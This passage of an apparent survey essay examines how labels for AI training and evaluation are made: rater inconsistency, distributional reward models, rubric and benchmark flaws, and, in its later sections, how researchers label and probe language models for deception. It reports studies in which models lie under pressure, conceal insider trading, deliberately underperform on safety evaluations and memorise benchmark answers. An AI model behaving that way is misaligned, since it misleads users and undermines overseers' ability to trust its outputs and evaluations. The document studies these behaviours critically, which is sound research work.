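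Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, to test whether rewording a prompt changed a rater's score. They picked out seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three made the same request in different words. On those three, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was more harmful, but raters scored it more than 15 points below the milder one 7.9% of the time.

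The paper also gives a broader figure for PluriHarms, that 35.7% of comparisons were inconsistent, which I would set aside.

It counts any difference of 15 points or more in all seven pairs, including the four where the scores ought to differ. In about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered worse. The 16.7% figure is more reliable, although it is based on only three pairs and on one researcher's judgement that the prompts in each pair were equivalent. In one of those pairs, only one prompt includes a request for "detailed steps".

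### Does removing inconsistent raters change the values?

The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100, but its appendix supports smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

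The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of the two.

Changing one verdict in nine still matters, especially because less consistent raters tended to find the prompts less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that ordinary aggregation gives unstable, permissive judgements too much weight.

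But "inconsistent" means something different in this part of the paper. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and measured how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random groups of that rater's scores. Li and colleagues wrote the prompts to range from benign to harmful, so a careful rater's scores should vary.

Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a question about warning signs to a request for methods. One rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another scores them 85, 85, 90, 90 and 95. The variances are 800 and 14. If the two raters' scores vary equally across other prompts, the second rater counts as far more consistent by this measure, though the first may have read more closely. The filter could therefore remove raters who distinguish between discussing a dangerous subject and helping someone do harm, and keep raters who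 find the whole subject harmful. A chatbot trained on the remaining labels would probably refuse more questions about warning signs.

So filtering can impose a value choice, even unintentionally. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and political traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, which is some evidence that filtering doesn't remove one group more than others. But it can still remove an opinion that people in every group hold.

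A filter based on repeated items would be easier to defend. Repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project, by the paper's estimate. The developer should then compare the average judgements of the raters it removes with those of the raters it keeps. A difference would need an explanation, but it wouldn't prove that the filter is biased, since careless raters may also answer differently.

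Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation for raters' contradictions, because the contradictions persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the type of content. The second reason is weak, because people probably also pay less attention to a greeting than to a question about a reactor. They also argue, rightly it seems, that a better statistical model of noise wouldn't solve the problem, because a rater with no opinion and a rater whose opinion depends on the wording need different remedies. They accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. They say it is still an open question whether filtering produces better reward models.

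One alternative to dropping raters altogether is *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025), which uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional aggregation did.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) keeps every rater's labels separate. Its model predicts each rater's toxicity score for a comment from the text, the rater's identity and the groups they belong to. A developer chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, for instance six women and six men, and the system draws matching raters and averages their predicted scores. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median result.

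On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions differed from individual raters' scores by an average of 0.61 points. The average error was 0.90 for a standard classifier, which predicts the same score for every rater, and 0.81 for a version given raters' groups but not their identities. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals, which is a good reason not to assume that one woman's label represents the views of women in general.

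Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to design juries. The share of non-white members was 2.9 times as high in the 16 juries they analysed as among the dataset's raters, and using these juries changed an average of 13.6% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Some of that change probably came from the new model rather than the juries, because the model was also better than the standard classifier at predicting the average score of the dataset's own raters. But the changed decisions were about more divisive comments, on which two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

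No matter who chooses the jury, the verdict again does not show how much the jurors disagreed, because a comment that splits them seven to five still either stays up or comes down.

### Predicting a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, keeps disagreement in the reward model itself. Instead of one score, the model gives each reply a range of scores, which in one version is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

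P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and spreads to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose reply A has a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 2, while reply B has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The formula gives A a 60% chance of winning, as in our vote. But A's wide spread suggests that some people strongly dislike it. At the 1st percentile, A scores −3.6 and B scores −0.1. Rewarding the average will train the chatbot to write replies like A, while rewarding any percentile below about the 38th will train it to write replies like B.

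The researchers tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They did not tell the model which criterion each rater had used. They then gave it pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model | Scored the harmful reply higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
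| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

(The distributional model here predicts a probability for each of several possible scores instead of a bell curve.)

The improvement came entirely from the choice of percentile, because with the average, the distributional model did worse than the standard one. Caution worked well here because the replies on which the two sets of labels differed were often dangerous. On other subjects, a low percentile gives a small group nearly a veto. If a few raters strongly object to any discussion of contraception, an accurate answer could score lower than an evasive one. The lab therefore has to decide how much weight to give the unhappiest raters, and on which subjects.

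It also has to decide how far to trust the predicted spread, which the model infers from choices. When Zhang and colleagues trained a bell-curve model in the same way on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, it identified strongly disputed pairs with AUCs of only 0.55 and 0.57, where guessing would score 0.5. Their own version, which also used ties and the strength of each preference, reached 0.62 and 0.58. For important decisions, asking more people is safer than relying on a model's prediction of disagreement.

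### Is the question at fault, or do people really disagree?

The format of a task can affect which items look contentious. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data in two tasks. In one, they scored each reply from 1 to 5, and in the other, they chose the better reply and said how much better it was. The same two students judged each pair in both tasks.

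Overall agreement was similar in the two tasks, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices, but the students mostly disagreed about different pairs in each. The two sets of pairs with large disagreements had an overlap of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets and chance would give a little over 0.1. Individual students expressed the same preference in both tasks only 60% of the time.

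Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on task design than on the items. They may be right, but no student did the same task twice, so some of the changes could be the ordinary inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. With only two raters per pair, one lapse can create or hide a large disagreement. It is safer to conclude that a single split vote is poor evidence that an item is contentious.

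When raters disagree, a developer can learn more by asking them further questions. Suppose a user writes that their dog has died. One reply explains how to arrange a cremation, the other offers sympathy, and raters split six to four over which is more helpful. The developer could start by asking the same raters again a week later. If many switch sides, they had no settled view, and the 60% mostly reflects passing impressions.

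If the raters hold firm, the developer could ask which reply is more practical and which is more comforting. If all ten agree on both answers, the disagreement comes from the word "helpful", which left each rater to decide which quality counted. Finally, the developer could ask which reply the chatbot should send. If the raters now agree, only the wording divided them. If they still split, and stay on the same sides when the format changes, they have different priorities, and rewording the question won't show that either side made a mistake. The chatbot might avoid the conflict by asking the user what they need.

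The order of these steps matters. If the developer begins with guidelines that tell raters to put comfort first, nearly everyone will choose the sympathetic reply, much as detailed guidelines led raters to agree almost unanimously in Röttger's study of hateful tweets. The labels would look as though nobody had ever disagreed.

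## Do rubrics, written principles and automatic checks remove the judgement?

Developers now train and test many models without asking anyone which reply is better overall. They can give a language model a rubric, which is a list of written criteria, and have it check a response against each one. They can write general principles and let a model decide which response follows them better. They can also use an automatic check, such as running software tests or comparing a number with a known answer. All three methods still depend on judgement, although they look more objective than a rater's impression. Somebody has to choose the criteria, principles or tests, and a model often has to interpret them.

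*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that shows where those choices end up, taken from a benchmark by the coding company Cognition. A program printed warnings in many places, and the task was to write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the same error output.

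A test that reads the printed output would pass this patch, because a user would see the same text either way. But FrontierCode's criteria come from each project's maintainers, who decide which patches to accept. One criterion for this task requires the whole message to go through LOG_WARNING. Otherwise, if a programmer later changed where that function sends its text, the message would be split between two places. This criterion is a "blocker", and a patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

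| Method of grading | Result for the same patch |
|---|---|
| A test compares the printed warnings with the expected text | Pass |
| FrontierCode's rubric, where the criterion is a blocker | 0% |
| An invented rubric where the criterion is worth 10% of the points and the patch meets all the others | 90% |
| A model applies the invented principle "prefer code that is easy to maintain" | Depends on how much weight the model gives to possible later changes |

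The difference between 90% and 0% comes from one maintainer's decision about whether this fault should stop a merge. The maintainer is entitled to decide that, but another might have accepted the patch and tidied it up later.

### Who writes the criteria?

Rubrics work best when experts write them. A doctor can't read every reply a chatbot gives, but can write down once what a good reply to a given patient should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical advice, works this way. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and physicians wrote the rubrics for its 5,000 health conversations.

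Even with good criteria, someone has to decide how to combine the results. The best models' average scores on HealthBench doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Under a weighted average, a reply that fails to send someone to hospital can still earn points for being clear and polite. A blocker, a criterion that fails the whole reply if missed, would prevent that, but it would also give a nearly perfect reply and a useless one the same score if both missed it.

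It also matters who writes the criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) compared criteria written by people with criteria written by models, using the MoReBench benchmark. Chiu and colleagues had published the benchmark in 2025 with rubrics by professional philosophers, who wrote 10 to 30 weighted criteria for each moral dilemma. A model judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and strong models had typically scored only 60% to 75%.

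Zhu and Lazar also gave three leading models the philosophers' task of listing criteria for 100 dilemmas. The models' lists captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the human criteria. When the same models were asked to analyse the dilemmas, they scored 68.2% to 71.9%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models recognise most of the relevant considerations but don't include them all in one answer, and many good essays don't either.

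LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Small models may have learned nearly as much about ethics as large ones, or a list of broad criteria may cover most of what a philosopher would write, regardless of its source. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The two kinds of author also emphasised different things. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted the criteria that only one kind of author included.

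| Kind of criterion | Only in human lists | Only in model lists |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective | 285 | 829 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |

Most of the models' additional criteria concerned how to present an analysis, such as framing the dilemma in a balanced way or suggesting practical steps. Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers wouldn't count these as moral considerations. The human lists more often included effects on someone's career or on public institutions. A developer who replaced the philosophers with models would therefore reward a more balanced and practical style, and give less weight to what might happen to the people involved.

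### The same answers, 18 points higher

Zhu and Lazar also ran an experiment that changed only the wording of the criteria. Under MoReBench's own instructions, a criterion should describe what most good responses would include and not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 human criteria against this rule and proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The rewrites changed 44% of the criteria. When the same judge rescored the same responses, the average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

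The models' ranking changed much less than their scores. The top three and bottom three stayed where they were. Someone could have used either version to choose between models, but would have got very different answers from the two about whether models reason well enough about ethics to be trusted.

Zhu and Lazar treat the original wording as a flaw, and the philosophers seem to have broken the benchmark's rule often. But looser criteria raise scores whether or not the old ones were too strict. When a human-written criterion and a model-written one made almost the same point, the human-written one often required more, such as that something be "suitable and humane" or be done "honestly". Dropping "humane" would make the criterion more general by removing a moral requirement. Since the rule is about generality, applying it faithfully would not lead a model to keep the word.

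### What a written principle leaves to the model

In Anthropic's constitutional method, introduced in 2022, developers write a set of principles. A model reads a prompt, two responses and one of the principles, then picks the response that better follows that principle. These picks replace raters' choices as the preference data for training a reward model. The principles may be public, but the reward model learns from the picks, so any tendency the judging model has in applying a principle becomes part of the definition of "better".

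Developers can also turn a written policy into a classifier. They can have a language model write or label many examples of allowed and forbidden text, then train a classifier on them. Or they can use a language model that reads the policy each time it classifies something, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, does. If the football forum from the earlier example decided to allow opinions about who should referee, it could edit the policy for the second kind of classifier, and the change would apply immediately. The first kind would keep applying the old policy until someone made new examples and retrained it.

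Reward models can read criteria too. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, added a written criterion c to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B, given c) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(c, A) − r(c, B)))

The score r now depends on the criterion c as well as the response, so A can win when c is brevity and lose when c is detail. To train the model this way, the researchers had GPT-4o write criteria that favoured one or the other response in existing pairs. An ordinary reward model has to learn one fixed ranking of each pair, but this one can learn both, and whoever writes the criterion chooses between them.

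A written criterion doesn't always settle which response is better. For their test set, Jin and colleagues had three PhD students write criteria and judge pairs of responses by them. They discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid, then another 15% because the students' preferences conflicted. Their reward model's preferences matched the students' on 73.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding ties. That figure doesn't cover the discarded items, where a developer would most want to know how the model applies a criterion.

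A policy can settle the questions its writers anticipated, such as which subjects to ban, which exceptions to allow and which rule takes priority. The model still has to decide what a word like "hostile" covers. That is why the judge's verdicts in Zhang's experiment were least consistent on copyright, which the definition of harm fitted poorly. But rewording didn't change the verdicts of the most capable judge that Weng and colleagues tested, so a policy's wording may settle more as models improve, at least for cases it covers.

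More specific criteria leave less to the judge's discretion but cover fewer cases. "Prefer code that is easy to maintain" applies to any patch but leaves nearly everything to the judge. "Send every line of a warning through LOG_WARNING" leaves the judge almost nothing to decide, but to write it, someone had to foresee that a model would split the message. Principles can also conflict, and researchers have begun to search for such conflicts systematically.

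### When tests reject working code

An automatic check doesn't need a judge. A program tests the response and assigns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Reinforcement learning then makes passing responses more likely. As with the loss functions in the first section, the calculation doesn't include the construct, which here is working code.

SWE-bench Verified, a test of AI programming that developers widely used after its release in August 2024, consists of 500 real problems from public Python projects. A model gets the problem description and the old code, but not the tests. Its patch has to pass tests for the fix and tests that check that nothing else has broken. The tests came from the programmers who fixed the original problems, and three experts reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones.

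OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%.

| Flaw | Share of audited problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a detail that isn't needed | 35.5% | A function must be called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description |
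| The tests check for something nobody asked for | 18.8% | The description covers one fault, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, so the rate of flawed problems across the whole benchmark is probably much lower. But even if the 362 problems it didn't audit were all perfect, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

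Models could pass some of the unfair tests if they had memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the description didn't specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software added this setting. Passing such tests meant writing what the original programmer had written, so a model that had seen the answer could do better than one that was simply good at programming.

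### When the answer key is wrong

A known answer can also be wrong, even though it seems safer than a set of tests because a number is either right or wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. GPT-6 Astra, using web search and other tools, got 49 right. At first it seemed to have missed several more, but when the researchers took these back to the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

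The researchers found these mistakes because Astra's answers differed from the key. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have had a reason to check it. Training with the faulty keys would have penalised Astra for correct answers.

Chandra and colleagues used numerical answers to avoid the errors a model judge might make in comparing formulas, but numerical answers can leave part of a question unchecked. One physicist asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid, for both fast and slow axions. The graded answer consists of two numbers, both for slow axions, so a solution with the wrong formula for fast axions could pass. After the final runs, an automated analysis also found two questions that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, and the researchers had to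 allow for more than one answer.

Problems like these are common in other physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine apparent model errors on six of them. Of 308 cases, 194 came from a faulty question or reference answer, 95 from a grader that rejected a correct answer, and only 19 from the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Another question didn't say which of two conventions to use, and the two conventions gave energies that differed by a factor of four.

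This is convincing evidence that the answer keys were unreliable, but the corrected scores probably overstate the models' ability. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the researchers removed 86 of the 202 questions. They had looked for flaws only among questions that the model had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs, so flawed questions where it happened to match a wrong key stayed in. Removing 86 questions on which it scored zero would by itself raise 47.3% to 82%. The result for CMT-Benchmark is more informative, because the experts reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and removed only one. The score there rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

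### Would a maintainer merge it?

Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

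The maintainers' judgements varied too. METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR's estimate of one half already allows for this. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models couldn't revise their work after review, as human contributors normally would.

METR found less evidence than OpenAI that the tests reject good work. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found valid patches for only one problem. The two results are compatible, because a test that would reject correct patches can also reject bad ones, and the patches reviewed may have been bad. METR's sample is also small.

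FrontierCode tries to fix both faults. Its maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and tried to find bad solutions that would pass their criteria and good ones that would fail. When a correct patch uses a different function name from the one in the tests, a language model adapts the tests. This would solve the get_annotation problem, but it also brings a model's judgement back into the automatic check.

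Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) sets a higher standard for what a maintainer would merge, with more requirements for correctness, design and thoroughness.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

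The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 8 points to 22. Stricter criteria may have exposed differences that the older version missed, but the new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 67% more files. The published scores don't separate the two causes.

FrontierCode's criteria are awkwardly similar to the tests that OpenAI rejected. The task description for LOG_WARNING doesn't mention multi-line warnings, just as the description in SWE-bench Verified didn't mention get_annotation. Cognition wants models to infer what a maintainer would expect, while OpenAI considers it unfair to test for unstated details. Both positions are reasonable, because a good programmer could foresee that a split warning might cause trouble later, but nobody could guess an arbitrary name. It is fair to test for an unstated requirement if a competent person could have inferred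 it from the task and the code.

### Grading real work by hand

The research group Epoch AI moved further away from automatic checks by giving models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Its staff graded the results by the standard they expect of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results for six models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on the hand-graded tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

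An earlier report on the project, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), suggests why an index can miss such a gap. It points out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. Epoch's tasks also require a model to gather context and decide what matters. Two models that are equally good at problems with a checkable answer can therefore differ in how well they do the rest of the job.

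The hand grades also reflect what one research organisation wants from its staff, and an employer that cared more about speed or cost might have ranked the models differently. How capable the models look depends on the scoring rule as well. Fable earned about 82% of the available credit on average, yet none of the six models fully met Epoch's standard on any task. Average credit is useful to a manager who can finish a nearly complete draft, but one who wants to hand over the work entirely would care whether the models fully met the standard.

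### Who can dispute the criteria?

Defenders of explicit criteria argue that people can read, dispute and revise them. This is a real advantage over an overall impression. OpenAI's engineers could point to the exact line that required get_annotation, and the physicists could find the faulty step in a derivation. If a rater had only clicked on the second reply, there would have been no stated reason to check or correct.

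The advantage is greatest when the dispute has an answer that both sides would accept. The physicists, for example, changed their solutions once they saw the mistakes. No derivation can show whether a criterion for moral reasoning should include the word "humane", but writing the criterion down at least lets people see that they disagree about the word and lets a developer say which version it chose.

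An exact score is misleading when it makes a narrow definition of ground truth look complete. A score of 49 out of 50 on TheoPhysEval is accurate for calculations that end in a checkable number. Chandra and colleagues stress that physicists also have to choose which questions to ask and turn them into calculations, and the benchmark tests neither. A developer who rewarded only checkable answers would be training a model on the part of physics that is easiest to grade.

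People can dispute only the parts of a test they can see, but publishing a test can ruin it. SWE-bench Verified was public, so engineers could find its faults, but models could also learn its answers in training. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to avoid this. It has published its general method and the LOG_WARNING example, so outsiders can argue about whether a split warning deserves a zero, but they can't find out how many of the other blockers are equally debatable.

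## How can anyone label a model as honest or deceptive?

A physicist can show that a model's answer is wrong by finding the faulty step in its calculation. To show that the answer was a lie, the physicist would also need to know that the model believed something else and meant to mislead. Doctors can check a diagnosis by examining tissue and seeing how the patient fares, but nobody can observe a belief or an intention directly, and researchers still disagree about whether language models have them.

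Developers want a classifier that could tell when a model is deceiving its users or testers. The classifier would have to learn from examples, and someone has to decide which of those examples are deceptive.

### Four definitions of a deceptive answer

The simplest definition counts every false statement as deceptive. Another counts anything a model writes after someone tells it to be dishonest. Researchers can also compare a model's statement with its answer when it has no reason to lie, and count a contradiction as a lie. Or they can have people or another model read the whole exchange and judge whether the conduct was deceptive.

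Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a heater has ever been recalled. The manufacturer recalled it last month.

| What happens | False statement? | Told to lie? | Contradicts its answer without pressure? | Deceptive in context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model hasn't heard of the recall and says no | Yes | No | No | No |
| The shop asks the model to protect sales; it knows of the recall but says no | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
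| For staff training, a manager asks the model to play a dishonest salesman; it knows of the recall but says no | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The shop asks the model to protect sales; it knows of the recall but says only, and truthfully, that every heater passes a safety test | No | No | No | Yes |

The four definitions disagree on every one of these answers. A classifier trained on the "told to lie" labels would learn to flag the training exercise and ignore the shop's real lie. The last column comes closest to what most people mean by deception, but its labels depend on what the judges know. They can't label the third answer correctly unless they know that the trainees are in on the exercise.

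*Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that have to balance honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, labels conduct in context. A language model judges each agent three times, and the majority verdict becomes the label. In one experiment with 100 agents, 28 made false claims and 38 misdirected someone, which would not count as deception under a definition that requires a false statement.

### How MASK compares a model with itself

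The best-known test for contradictions is MASK, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define lying as stating something that differs from one's belief, intending that someone accept it as true. Each of the 1,500 test items concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model first answers a prompt that gives it a reason to lie, such as a request for a misleading press statement. It then answers neutral questions about the same claim three times. For yes-or-no claims, it also answers two indirect questions.

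A second model works out what each reply asserts, and a program compares these assertions. If the tested model's neutral answers are inconsistent, it counts as having no belief, and if it dodges the question under pressure, it counts as evasive, but neither counts as lying.

Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest by MASK's definition (−0.60). A lab that labelled every false statement as dishonest would have concluded that scale was making its models more honest. MASK's definition may explain part of the negative correlation, because smaller models gave consistent neutral answers less often, and a model with no consistent belief can't lie under MASK's rules.

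Ren and colleagues wrote MASK's scenarios so that a false answer would plausibly mislead someone. They describe intent as "built into the fabric of the examples" and don't check each reply for it. To test the labels, they compared 150 automatic labels with those of people following the same steps by hand, and the two matched 86.4% of the time. This shows that the judging model usually reads replies correctly, but not that the replies were lies. They also asked GPT-4o to step out of its role and say whether its previous answer was true. Its reports matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases labeled honest or lying. This is better evidence that the model could tell its answer was false, but a model that was only playing a part would also report that its answer was untrue.

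### Detectors that learn from instructed dishonesty

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input, and researchers hope that probes can detect deception that isn't apparent from the text. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe an influential probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built in 2025, and they test the same approach.

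The training examples are simple statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Each appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers supply the statement, so the model doesn't choose what to say. They also leave out the activations for the last few word fragments, so that the probe can't learn from whether the statement turns out to be true. The label records only which instruction the model received, so even a true statement counts as deceptive if it follows the instruction to pretend to be deceptive.

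These crude labels worked surprisingly well. Goldowsky-Dill's probe reached AUCs above 0.96 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. But it also sometimes flagged honest replies as deceptive.

Natarajan and colleagues got much less consistent results with Gemma 2 9B, a small model. They tried the original pair of instructions and then others aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under social pressure.

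| Test set | AUC with the original instructions | AUC with the best specialised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Lies the model was explicitly told to tell | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, lies about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of ten test sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The original probe did best on tests whose labels, like its training labels, came from an instruction to lie. On known facts it did worse than guessing. The scores in the right-hand column are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best probe for each test after seeing the scores. They also made new test sets for 16 kinds of deception by prompting the model to deceive in each of those ways. The matching probe beat the original on 12 of them, but that is only weak evidence about deception that nobody requested.

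Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Since the instructions supply the labels, we would expect this if the operational definition matters more than the facts it is applied to.

### What else such labels may teach

Natarajan and colleagues think that their probes detect an intent to deceive, but the labels fit other explanations equally well, such as the model playing a dishonest character. The original probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company, even by leaving things out. The model truthfully answered a question about whether Boeing had known of software problems before two crashes, but the original probe classified its answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may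 react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. A probe trained on instructions about outright lies classified the answer correctly.

Instructed lies may also differ in kind from unprompted ones. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 9.4% of the time when lying was merely useful and 87.5% of the time when told to, so instructions make it easier to collect a large training set of lies. But the unprompted lies relied less often on omissions and invented policies. The instructions also included a deceptive role and worked examples, which may account for some of the difference.

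A simple game shows how a probe can learn the wrong target without its developer noticing. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret, either 0 or 1, and trained some of them to reveal it to an ally and lie about it to a rival. When the model talks to an ally, the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations gets identical labels for both, so its training data doesn't determine which one it detects.

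With one trained model, such a probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. The called-for answer is always the opposite of the truth there, so the same probe had an AUC of 0.994 for that answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, labelled with the true value, had an AUC of 1.000. A developer who used only the first probe might have wrongly concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth when it lied. The second probe also had about twice as much training data, so separating the truth from the called-for answer may not explain the whole improvement. The secret was written in the prompt, which makes it easier to recover than something the model has to work out.

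### Why reliable test labels are missing

Bilal Chughtai, who worked with Goldowsky-Dill on the 2025 probe, later helped write one of the main critiques of such work, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). The paper mostly concerns *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers can't test whether any detector recognises strategic deception, because they don't have enough examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty.

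One difficulty is telling a strategy from a habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have misled its owner about needing the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. We could test this by watching how the dog behaves with a clearly sceptical owner. A single transcript can't show whether a model is using a strategy or a habit, but researchers can change what the prompt implies about the listener and check whether the model's answers change accordingly.

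Role-play also makes it hard to label a model as honest or deceptive. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention with a steady voice, then gave its word that everything was secure. MASK would label this dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But the documents don't exist, and a reader could reasonably take the reply for fiction. Smith and colleagues found that most of the models they asked judged MASK's prompts to be much less realistic than prompts from real developers. They acknowledge that asking the question may itself have made the models suspicious.

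A prompt can also change what a model believes, if it believes anything. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini was very hard to talk out of the idea, but it almost always dropped its MASK roles when told to stop role-playing. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake. A test for contradictions would still label the claim a lie, because Gemini gives a different name without the prompt.

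### The remedies they consider

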